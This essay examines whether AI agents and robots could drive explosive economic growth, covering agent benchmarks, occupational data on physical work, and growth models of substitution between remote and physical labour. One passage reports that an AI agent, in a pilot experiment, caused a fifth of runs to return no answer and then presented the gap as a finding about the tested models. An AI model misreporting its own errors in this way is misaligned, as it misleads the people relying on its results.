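# Physical work, robots and the growth of an economy of digital workers

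## Digital workers and the work that needs a body

A digital worker is a mind that runs on computers and does paid work. Today's digital workers are AI systems, mostly agents, which are programs built around a language model that can use a browser, write and run code, and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Future digital workers might also include brain emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains that would behave as those people do. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined a whole economy of ems. Digital workers are suited to remote tasks, which can be done entirely through a computer and a network connection, but they cannot do physical tasks such as carrying a mattress upstairs.

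Much of the interest in digital workers comes from an argument about economic growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies where AI is heading, sets it out briefly in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. The human population can't double in a year, but AI companies have been roughly doubling their chips each year. If software can fully substitute for people, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and the economy with it. But software can't fully substitute for people on its own, because a good part of paid work consists of lifting, mending, driving, washing and building, which it can't do without a machine to act through. The argument therefore depends on either robots or some reason to think that the physical part of the economy would not hold back the rest.

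### Desk work at the end of 2026

The growth argument in its full form assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. AGI does not exist yet. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects it to transform industry, but in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) he puts current systems well short of it, and attempts to automate his own job failed.

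Today's digital workers are very uneven in ability. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Yet agents still fail at most ordinary freelance commissions. The best evidence on these comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including ring designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an agent's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the test came out in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase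 in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%.

Agents do much better where a program can check the answer. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual filing into structured data, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completes 45.9%. The leaderboard has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

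An AI model can meet most of the criteria for a task and still produce work that an employer would not accept. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. The researchers had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

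OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also cautions that a long horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a whole job. Its tasks are mostly software tasks, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and the human times come from people new to the project. Most jobs involve other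 people and a lot of background knowledge.

Some physical work also needs more reliability than AI agents have shown. GPT-6 Astra came top on ShellBench, a test of personal errands across email, calendars and receipts, but it succeeded in all three identical runs of a task less than half the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. An office can tolerate this because someone can check a draft before it goes out, but a machine that lifts hospital patients would have to be far more reliable.

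### Copying software and building machines

An AI model is a large file of numbers. An operator can add a second worker by loading the file onto another set of chips and starting it, which takes minutes if the chips are available. The copy starts with every skill of the original. By contrast, a lineman, who repairs overhead power lines, takes years to train and can then work on only one pole at a time.

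A robot's control program copies as easily as any other software, so a skill that one machine has acquired can pass to every machine of the same model overnight. But each robot also needs its own actuators, which are devices such as motors, arms and grippers that turn control signals into motion or force. Somebody has to refine the metal for each actuator, wind the coils, cut the gears, and then assemble, test and ship it, and the ten-thousandth arm takes about as much metal as the first.

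The number of digital workers is limited by the chips available to run them. Epoch AI roughly estimated how many OpenAI's hardware could run in late 2025. GPT-5, then the company's main model, produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to some 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's blended estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the AI can do.

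More recently, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They found that the hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. For scale, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

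Even a digital worker needs physical equipment, including a share of a data centre's chips, cooling and power supply. It also costs money to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of national output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. People pour the concrete and pull the cable for this infrastructure, and Li and Bye warn that slow construction could delay the use of new chips.

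### Why a job needs somebody there

Jobs can need a body for different reasons, and the reason determines what kind of machine, if any, could take over.

Physical work often involves handling objects or people. A crop picker finds a ripe strawberry, pulls it off without bruising it and sets it in a tray. A care aide helps a frail person from bed to chair. This work takes hands, or a substitute for them, with enough strength and some ability to sense how hard they are gripping.

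When a job consists of operating a machine, the machine already supplies the force. An excavator digs with a hydraulic arm, and the driver contributes judgement and the movement of a few levers. Cameras and electronic controls might replace both without anything that looks like a robot.

Some workers are on site mainly to sense what is going on. An electrician tracing a fault looks behind panels, listens for a buzz and takes readings in places that have no meter. Sometimes a cheap camera, or a phone held by an untrained helper, would be enough.

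Some workers have to be present because the law or the customer requires a human. Many places reserve certain electrical work for licensed people, and Binder grants that we may still want humans to babysit and sing. Better robots would not remove this dependence on people, though changes in the law or in taste might.

A single job can involve all of these. The lineman drives a bucket truck, judges a pole by looking at it and tapping it, splices cable in thick gloves, and follows safety rules that assume a trained human crew. Crop picking and care work are manual jobs, in which workers spend most of the day handling things or people. The electrician and the lineman have field jobs, which take them to a different place each time. This makes field jobs harder to adapt for robots, because a factory owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, but nobody can rearrange every attic where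 an electrician works.

Tests of AI can exclude work that doesn't need a body. Scale Labs left physical labour out of its freelance test, along with work that involves direct client contact, such as tutoring, which a person can do over a video link.

### Controllers, bodies and numbers

People who say that robots are not ready may mean that no controller is good enough to run the robot's body, that no robot body is physically capable of the task, or that there are too few robot bodies. These are separate problems, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A video of a robot folding laundry shows that a particular controller and body can fold that laundry in that room, but not whether anyone could make ten million such robots.

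Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also control a robot, because some of those jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance and sees through its sensors, is itself a remote task, so AGI could do it by definition. This makes the conclusion hard to dispute but less informative than it looks. Digital workers may take over accounts and contracts long before they can do *every* remote task, and robot control could be one of the later tasks they master.

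There is some reason to expect AI to master physical work later than computer work. AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than the headline figures, though both double roughly twice a year. On those numbers, visual computer use trails by about three years. Controlling a robot arm is a different task from using a computer, so the lag for robots could be longer or shorter.

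Whether a robot's body can do a task is easier to test, because a person can operate it in place of the missing controller. If the person can do the task through the machine, the hardware is good enough. Binder concludes that hardware is not what holds robots back. He points out that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, that people have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control, and that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

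The teleoperation record is good evidence for the tasks it covers. But Binder himself says that remote control was economical only where a person could not be present, so we can learn little from the record about whether such machines can match a person's speed and cost on ordinary work. The hook seems to be weaker evidence, because the farmer who uses one usually has another hand, two legs and a lifetime of practice at keeping balance.

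The remaining question is how many robot bodies there will be. A humanoid is a robot of roughly human size and shape, built to work in places designed for people. Binder expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes because its parts resemble a car's. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. If it replaces only a 40-hour week, it takes 25 weeks, before repairs, power and computing. Such a short payback shows that buyers would want a great many robots, but not how soon factories could deliver them.

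### Jobs, scarce inputs and growth

The share of the workforce that seems to need a body depends a good deal on whether one counts occupations or the tasks within them, which are listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Electricians do physical work but also write price quotes. Scientists whose work seems purely mental may spend much of the week at a laboratory bench, as *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* notes about biology. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, warn that even high scores on well-defined digital tasks would not imply end-to-end automation of a digital profession.

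When software takes over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining tasks matter more. Epoch AI gives the example of its own podcast. If an AI becomes better than the staff at preparing questions, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. OpenAI similarly expects the research tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its people's effort and become bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits total output, however plentiful the other inputs are. In a job that includes physical tasks, those are likely to be the ones left.

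Economists measure how much a bottleneck limits output with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a removal firm employs booking clerks and people who carry furniture, and it gets a thousand more clerks for free. They answer every call at once and plan better routes, and perhaps each crew fits in one more job a week. Then the number of moves stops rising, because the clerks cannot carry furniture. The elasticity here is below 1, and the scarcer input holds output back. If the clerks could instead keep finding ways to avoid the carrying, such as arranging for customers to swap furniture with whoever is moving out of the new house, the elasticity might be above 1, and the firm could keep growing by adding clerks alone.

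Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, whereas Binder calculates that a fully automated one could double its physical output roughly every year. Modest differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in size. In ten years, a stock of 1,000 robots grows to more than a million if it doubles every year, but to 32,000 if it doubles every two years.

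No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Occupational data can show how many people now do work that needs a body, but not how much of it a machine could take over. Growth models trace what would follow if only desk work became cheap, for an assumed elasticity. Laboratory tests show what a controller and a body can do under chosen conditions, and deployed robots and driverless vehicles show how much of that remains practical given weather, customers and repair costs. The record of people who take instructions from software bears on whether people could fill in for missing robots. Production records show how fast manufacturers have expanded in the past. Scenarios follow an imagined economy of copied workers step by step, and are only as good as their assumptions. Finally, governments compile input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Economists can use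 these to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. This rate is an upper limit for a given set of production methods, and actual growth would be slower to the extent that people consumed some of the output.

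## Counting the jobs and tasks that need a body

Researchers who want to know how much work needs a body usually start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks in each occupation. People who do the job, or experts on it, rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) gives a total of 18,796 task statements. Many recur in slightly different words across occupations, so O*NET's analysts also link the statements to 2,087 broader descriptions called detailed work activities, such as threading wire through conduit. Separate questionnaires cover working conditions, such as how often the worker is outdoors or wears protective equipment.

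To count the jobs or tasks that need a body, a researcher has to choose a unit (occupation, task or activity), decide which ones qualify, and weight them, usually by the number of people in each occupation. O*NET gives little help with the second step. Its questionnaires do not yet have an item on remote work, though according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) a future release will add one. Until then, researchers use answers to other questions as proxies or write their own labels.

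### Jobs that people could do at home

The best-known count dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when economists wanted to know how many people could keep working under lockdown. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) ruled out home working for any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions drawn from O*NET's questionnaires. Some conditions concern the surroundings, such as most workers being outdoors every day or the average worker being exposed to infection at least once a week. Others concern the work itself, such as handling objects, operating vehicles, repairing machines or inspecting equipment, if workers rate the activity as very important. Using email less than once a month or placing a heavy emphasis on serving the public also ruled an occupation out. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages.

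Dingel and Neiman treat the 37% as an upper bound, because their conditions rule out only jobs that people clearly cannot do at home. As a check, each of them scored the occupations by hand. Their scores agreed in about 85% of cases, and they classed slightly fewer occupations as possible to do at home than the conditions did. Some of the results from the conditions are odd. Childcare workers, photographers and couriers count as able to work from home, while travel agents and fundraisers do not. Nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers also count as able to work from home, which made sense in April 2020. Reclassifying them would lower the 37% by about six percentage points.

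Whether a job can be done at home is an imperfect proxy for whether it can be done without a body. A childminder can work at home, but the work is still physical. Some 8.6% of US jobs are excluded from the at-home count only because they involve serving the public, and part of that service could be provided through a screen. Correcting these two errors would move the figure in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which correction would be larger.

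Employers allow remote work in far fewer than 37% of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, which asks US employers what their jobs require, found that telework was available to 14.7% of workers in 2025. For *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read nearly 600 million job advertisements in five countries. They counted an advertisement as remote if it allowed at least one day a week away from the workplace. In occupations that Dingel and Neiman had classed as suitable for home, an average of 16% of US advertisements in 2025 were remote. In the unsuitable occupations the average was 4%, though it reached 38% in one of them.

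Hansen and colleagues also found large differences in remote work between employers in the same industry hiring for the same occupations. They conclude that in many occupations remote work depends on how managers design jobs as well as on what the technology permits. The advertisements understate remote work somewhat, since an employer may allow it without advertising it. The low averages are also weak evidence of how much work digital workers could do, because a manager who wants staff in the office for teamwork might still use software for the staff's spreadsheet work.

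### Tasks inside mixed jobs

To find out which tasks AI agents with control of a computer might soon automate, Epoch AI had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every task in O*NET as remote or not. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 18% had all of their top three.

The 34% is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37% but doesn't confirm it, because the two numbers measure different things. The 37% is the share of jobs that someone could do entirely at home. The closest equivalent in Epoch AI's results is the 13%, which is far lower. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the pandemic, which it says lowered people's standards for doing a job adequately from a distance, as when doctors began seeing patients by video. The rules also differ in strictness. Epoch AI rules out an occupation if even one of its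 top five tasks is awkward to do remotely, whereas Dingel and Neiman would count that task only if it affected one of their 15 conditions. They also weighted occupations by employment, so occupations with more workers count for more in their total.

Remote tasks are heavily concentrated in desk jobs. If they were spread randomly across occupations, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have five remote tasks out of five, but 13% do. Remote tasks make up 34% of all tasks, so some must be in other occupations. If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, about a quarter of the tasks in those other occupations are remote. These include the price quotes, schedules and inspection records prepared by people who otherwise work with their hands. Software could do these tasks without a robot, which would leave workers more time for the rest of the job.

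### Strength, weather and the size of the manual occupations

The Occupational Requirements Survey avoids the problem of labels by recording specific physical demands. In 2025, 30.3% of US workers had sedentary jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) defines these as jobs that involve lifting no more than 10 pounds and sitting for at least two-thirds of the day. Another 33.7% had light jobs, which involve lifting up to 25 pounds, 29.1% had medium jobs, and 6.9% had heavy or very heavy ones. About 35% of workers had to work outdoors at times, and the average worker sat for 44.9% of the day.

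The share of jobs that count as physical depends heavily on the definition. *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026), a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, reports that 20.2% of workers have to push or pull with their hands or arms, while more than 99.5% need gross manipulation, meaning gripping, holding or turning things with the hand. The second measure would count even software development as physical work. Physical jobs seldom require unusual strength, and much more often require being in the right place and handling ordinary objects.

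The table shows the size of some large occupational groups, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Dingel and Neiman's estimate of how many jobs in each group people could do at home. The last column comes from the 2024 round of the requirements survey.

| Occupational group | Share of US jobs, May 2024 | Could work at home | Have to work outdoors at times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and moving materials | 8.9% | 3% | 54.0% |
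| Preparing and serving food | 8.8% | 0% | 35.7% |
| Production | 5.7% | 1% | 12.8% |
| Healthcare support | 4.8% | 2% | not published |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Sales | 8.7% | 28% | 34.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 65% | 4.1% |

The first five groups make up 32.3% of employment, not counting repairers, cleaners and farm workers. Most of these people do not make or build anything. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025) lists 8.7 million workers in production occupations in May 2024. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 6.4 million for construction and extraction in May 2025, including 1.1 million construction labourers. Transport and food service each employ more people than either of these groups. Of the manual groups with a published figure, production workers are the least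 likely to have to work outdoors.

### Work in poorer countries

Dingel and Neiman extended their count to 85 other countries using employment figures from the UN's International Labour Organization. More than 40% of jobs in Sweden and the United Kingdom could be done from home, but fewer than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with less than a third of US income per head, the share may be only half that of the United States.

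Even these shares are probably too high for poorer countries, because the labels describe each occupation as Americans do it. Dingel and Neiman cite the economist Fernando Saltiel, who used surveys of workers' own tasks in ten developing economies and found that between 5% and 23% of jobs could be done from home. For Ghana he found roughly 5%, where the American labels gave 14%. Another group they cite pointed out that small family farms could keep operating under lockdown, and that counting farmers as home workers raises the share a good deal in some poor countries. That is reasonable for a study of infection, but these farmers still do physical work.

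The world's work is therefore more physical than America's, and it is also lower paid. Binder's estimate that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks assumed that a worker costs $30 an hour. At $3 an hour, the same robot would take more than a year to pay for itself. So a country where much of the work is physical doesn't necessarily have strong demand for robots.

### The jobs that a growing industrial economy would need

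In 2026 Binder used a different base for his count: the jobs needed in an economy whose aim is to build more of itself. He used US input-output tables and his own estimates of what chips and robots would cost to calculate the mix of industries in an economy that keeps today's production methods but replaces human labour with machines. That economy consists largely of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. It has almost no waiters, doctors, babysitters, teachers or lawyers, because it can keep adding robots without them. Binder calls the remaining occupations the "core".

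He then broke the core occupations down into O*NET's detailed work activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them:

- More than half of the work is either unnecessary in an automated economy or within reach of a remote worker. The remote part is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination.
- Another 6% is operating machines such as cars and cranes, where sensors and a controller could take the place of the driver.
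- Sensing accounts for 8%. A person reads an instrument, measures a part or looks at something and judges it, and Binder would put a fixed sensor there, or send a cheap drone.
- The remaining 33% needs movement and manual dexterity.

Factory jobs account for about half of this manual third, field work for 32%, and maintenance and repair for 18%. Those are roughly 17%, 11% and 6% of all the work in the core. Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate and maintenance the hardest, because breakdowns are irregular and repairers have to work around whatever is already installed. He says the boundaries are rough. Factory workers spend some time mending machines, and much of what maintenance workers do is routine servicing.

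The 33% applies to the core, not to today's whole workforce. The core excludes almost all food preparation and patient support, which occupy 13.6% of American workers. That base suits Binder's question of how fast industry could expand, because a shortage of robot waiters would not slow down a robot factory. A count of present-day jobs that need hands would have to add back waiters, care aides and cleaners.

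Binder's figures are surprisingly low. Machine operation, sensing and handwork together make up 47% of the core, yet Epoch AI's labels class 66% of tasks in the whole US economy as not remote. Heavy industry presumably needs bodies more than the average employer does, so the difference probably comes from the method. Binder removes tasks that would disappear along with human workers, which Epoch AI has no reason to do. He also counts activities rather than tasks, which matters a good deal for a job like an electrician's.

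### An electrician's job, task by task

O*NET's *Electricians* lists 21 tasks. The table sorts them into Binder's classes, along with 16 of the detailed work activities O*NET lists for the occupation. Some of the classifications are debatable, but they follow his descriptions as closely as the wording allows.

| Class | What the electrician does | Tasks (of 21) | Activities (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
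| Not needed | Keeps a licence and job knowledge current | 1 | 1 |
| Remote | Reads blueprints, plans layouts, directs and trains others, advises management, estimates costs, keeps records and orders supplies | 6 | 8 |
| Machine operation | Runs generators and floodlights or drives vehicles in an emergency | 1 | 0 |
| Sensing | Tests circuits, diagnoses faults, inspects for hazards | 3 | 2 |
| Movement and dexterity | Pulls cable through conduit, works from ladders, connects wires, fastens boxes to walls, makes parts, digs trenches and so on | 10 | 5 |

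An electrician's job is 48% work that needs hands and 33% work that needs no body when counted by tasks. Counted by activities, only 31% needs hands and 56% needs no body, which is close to Binder's result for the entire core. An electrician is clearly a manual worker, but the activity list makes the job look like office work because it lumps handwork together and splits desk work up. "Install electrical components, equipment, or systems" appears to cover connecting wires, attaching ground leads and fastening boxes, which are separate tasks, while the single task of directing or training workers becomes two activities. Weighting activities by the number of people who perform them does not correct this within an occupation. Binder's 33% may therefore be well below the share of working time that needs hands.

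In O*NET's survey, 96% of electricians said they use their hands continually or almost continually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* reports that they are on their feet for 88.7% of the workday and that employers routinely allow fewer than 0.5% of them to telework. They sit for the other 11.3% of the day, which includes any driving as well as paperwork, and 58% of electricians have to drive. Electricians stand for some of the tasks that could be done remotely, such as checking a blueprint on site or telling an apprentice what to do next. Even so, a digital worker that took over every remote task would probably free much less than a third of an electrician's hours.

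Weighting the 21 tasks by O*NET's importance scores leaves the hands-on share unchanged at 48%. Keeping a licence current scores 83 out of 100, the same as connecting wires to circuit breakers.

The sensing class raises a different problem, because people often have to use their hands to see. O*NET describes diagnosis as using test equipment and hand tools to locate the cause of a breakdown and correct it. A sensor can replace the electrician's eyes only where someone has already fitted one, and in an old building someone first has to take the panel off. If all three sensing tasks need hands, the hands-on share rises to 13 of 21 tasks, or 62%. Even the licence is a doubtful case, since it becomes unnecessary only when the law no longer requires a licensed person.

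### Labels, hours and redesigned jobs

Epoch AI's author checked a small random selection of GPT-4o's labels, and they seemed accurate. Such a check would catch gross errors but would probably miss a consistent bias on borderline tasks, such as inspecting equipment that a camera might not show well enough. A small bias repeated over thousands of tasks could move the 34% by several points. Hansen and colleagues tested their own model much more thoroughly, using 30,000 human classifications, and it was 98% accurate. But their model classified what an advertisement says, which a careful reader can settle, while deciding whether a task *could* be remote takes judgement. Dingel and Neiman sometimes disagreed on this even for whole occupations.

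None of the three counts measures hours. O*NET records how often workers perform a task, on a scale from yearly or less to hourly or more, but a daily task may take five minutes or most of the day. This can cause a large error for a single occupation, as it seems to for electricians. Across the whole economy the errors may partly cancel out, because the error for desk jobs runs in the opposite direction. Software developers sit for 97.1% of the day, so any physical tasks O*NET lists for them presumably take very little time. The average American worker sits for 44.9% of the day, including some time spent driving, so Epoch AI's 34% is at least plausible as a share of working time.

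A harder problem is that every count describes jobs as employers have arranged them around human workers, and employers will rearrange them when the cost of labour changes. Binder gives examples from industries that have already done so. Manufacturers build and test whole power rooms in a factory and crews lower each one into place, so much of the electrician's work moves to the factory. At airlines and data centres, the technician on site often only has to swap out a failed module, which is then repaired on a bench. Builders of new plants could go further and lay cables where a machine can reach them.

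Redesign works best on things that nobody has built yet. Binder expects work in cramped places on older equipment to stay manual for some time, and many buildings are old. Cheaper desk work could also increase the demand for physical work. If plans, permits and price quotes cost almost nothing, more people may decide to rewire their houses, which still requires someone to pull the cable. How far output could grow then depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work, which can't be read from a list of tasks.

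## Growth models in which only desk work is automated

Economists describe how remote and physical work combine with a production function, an equation that gives total output for any mixture of inputs. Epoch AI used the following one to estimate how much the US economy would grow if digital workers took over every remote task and no physical ones:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, R and N are the amounts of remote and physical work, and A is the level of technology. α is the weight on remote work, and it equals remote work's share of income today if R and N both equal 1 in today's economy. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer kind of work holds output back, while a ρ between 0 and 1 puts σ above 1.

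The equation represents digital workers as a very large increase in R. Epoch AI considers 100- to 1,000-fold increases, which would take tens of billions of digital workers.

### Where output stops growing

Suppose that σ is below 1. Then ρ is negative, so R^ρ gets smaller as R gets larger. As R grows without limit, the remote term vanishes and leaves

Y = A(1 − α)^(1/ρ) × N

Output now depends only on technology and physical work. Dividing this by today's output gives the ceiling, which is the largest multiple of today's output that the economy can reach:

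(1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In its pessimistic scenario, Epoch AI sets σ at 0.5 and α at 0.34, the share of tasks it had labelled remote. The exponent σ/(1 − σ) is then 1, so output can rise to at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its original level, however many digital workers there are. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in remote work, which multiplies output by 1.44.

Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced desk workers move to physical work. If 34 of every 100 workers did remote work and 66 did physical work, 17 would move and the physical workforce would grow by 26%. That would raise the ceiling to about 1.9, slightly less than the doubling Epoch AI describes. If all 34 moved, the ceiling would be 2.3. A 1.9-fold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 6.7% a year, more than three times the 2% of a normal economy. This source of growth would then run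 out.

In the optimistic scenario, σ is 10, and output has no ceiling and grows more than tenfold. Epoch AI considers this scenario more likely. The table shows output as a multiple of today's for several elasticities, assuming α is 0.34 and nobody changes jobs.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the remote work | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
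| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 42 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | no limit |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | no limit |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling when the elasticity σ is below 1, but if σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is too high to matter much. With 100 times as much remote work, an economy with σ at 0.9 produces almost as much as one with σ at 1. Whether σ is closer to 0.5 or to 4 makes a far bigger difference.

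The elasticity also determines who earns the income. Epoch AI compares two industries that machines transformed. Farming became so productive that it shrank to 1–2% of US output, because people wanted only so much food, whereas cheap textiles became a larger part of the British economy. If σ is 0.5 and the amount of remote work grows 100-fold, remote work's share of income falls from 34% to about 0.5%, and nearly all the rest goes to people who do physical work.

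Both numbers that go into the formula have problems. The weight α should be a share of income, but Epoch AI's 34% is a share of tasks. Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people could do at home earned 46% of US wages, and using that share as α would raise the 1.5 to 1.85. But wages are only part of income, and the equation leaves out what goes to the owners of buildings and machines, so 34% may be about right by accident.

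The bigger problem is that σ stays constant however much remote work grows relative to physical work. At σ = 10, the same number of builders, drivers and nurses would support 31 times as much output. Some of that increase is conceivable, since better planning saves labour and people can spend more of their money on digital goods and services. But firms make the easiest substitutions first, so an elasticity that held for the first doubling of remote work could be much too high for later ones.

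### The shift to home working in 2020

Epoch AI favors a high σ largely because of evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers shifted to working from home in 2020, and output fell by less than many economists had expected. Epoch AI argues that if remote and physical work were poor substitutes, the sudden loss of in-person work should have reduced output far more. It also estimated σ at 12.9 by fitting the production function to US data going back to 2008, though the estimate's author takes it with "a huge grain of salt".

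The essay gives the fall in gross domestic product (GDP) as about 9.2%, from $20.9 trillion a year at the end of 2019 to $19.1 trillion in the second quarter of 2020, but those dollar figures imply a fall of 8.6%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated at the time that real GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 5.0% in the first quarter of 2020 and 31.4% in the second, or about 10% over the two quarters (BEA, 2020). Statistical agencies revise such estimates for years, so Epoch AI may have taken its percentage from a later version. The discrepancy matters little, because even an agreed figure for the fall in GDP would be a poor guide to σ.

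Home working changed where people did remote tasks, but it turned few physical tasks into remote ones. An accountant who does the payroll at the kitchen table is doing the same task as before. The fit seems to count each person who went home as a unit of N that became a unit of R, and if so, it would almost automatically produce a high σ.

A better test would look at what happened when tasks that need a body stopped, but many of the most important ones continued. Nurses, lorry drivers, farm workers and linemen still went to work, and many of the jobs that disappeared were in restaurants, hotels and travel. The staff at home were also people, so they could still do physical tasks such as carrying a monitor home or going in to restart a server.

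Even if nothing else changed, economists could learn little about σ from a cut in physical work unless the cut were very large. Small changes in an input affect output roughly in proportion to that input's share of income, whatever the elasticity. In Epoch AI's production function, a 10% fall in N lowers output by 6.8% if σ is 0.5 and by 6.6% if σ is 10. Economists could not tell those two figures apart in the data for 2020, when so much else changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Second-Quarter Fall in GDP* notes that fear as well as lockdown policies kept shoppers at home, and BEA (2020) warned that its figures could not separate out the effects of the pandemic. Some of the fall in GDP therefore came from losing customers rather than workers, so the loss of in-person work may have lowered output by even less than the headline figure.

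Another possible explanation, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that σ is low but far more than a third of tasks can be done remotely. Epoch AI argues that the distinction hardly matters, because a larger remote share also means a large effect from automation. The formula doesn't support this. With σ at 0.5 and a remote share of 60%, the ceiling is 2.5 times today's output before anyone changes jobs. That would be a huge change, but far less than the tenfold growth that Epoch AI thinks probable.

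### Elasticities borrowed from other kinds of work

Epoch AI also looks at how easily employers substitute between skilled and unskilled workers, because graduates are more likely to have jobs they can do remotely. It cites *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier research. The meta-analysis covered 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 72 studies, most of them between 1 and 3. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others, Havranek and colleagues put the average at 4, with a lower bound of 2.

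An earlier working paper by the same economists weakens this support for a high σ. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2020) started from 729 estimates and arrived at a corrected elasticity of 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. The corrections apply to the inverse of the elasticity, so a moderate change in the inverse can change the elasticity a lot. An inverse of 1.25 means an elasticity of 0.8, and an inverse of 0.25 means 4. The later paper was published in a journal and probably deserves more weight, but a proxy that can fall on either side of 1 is weak evidence for the value of σ.

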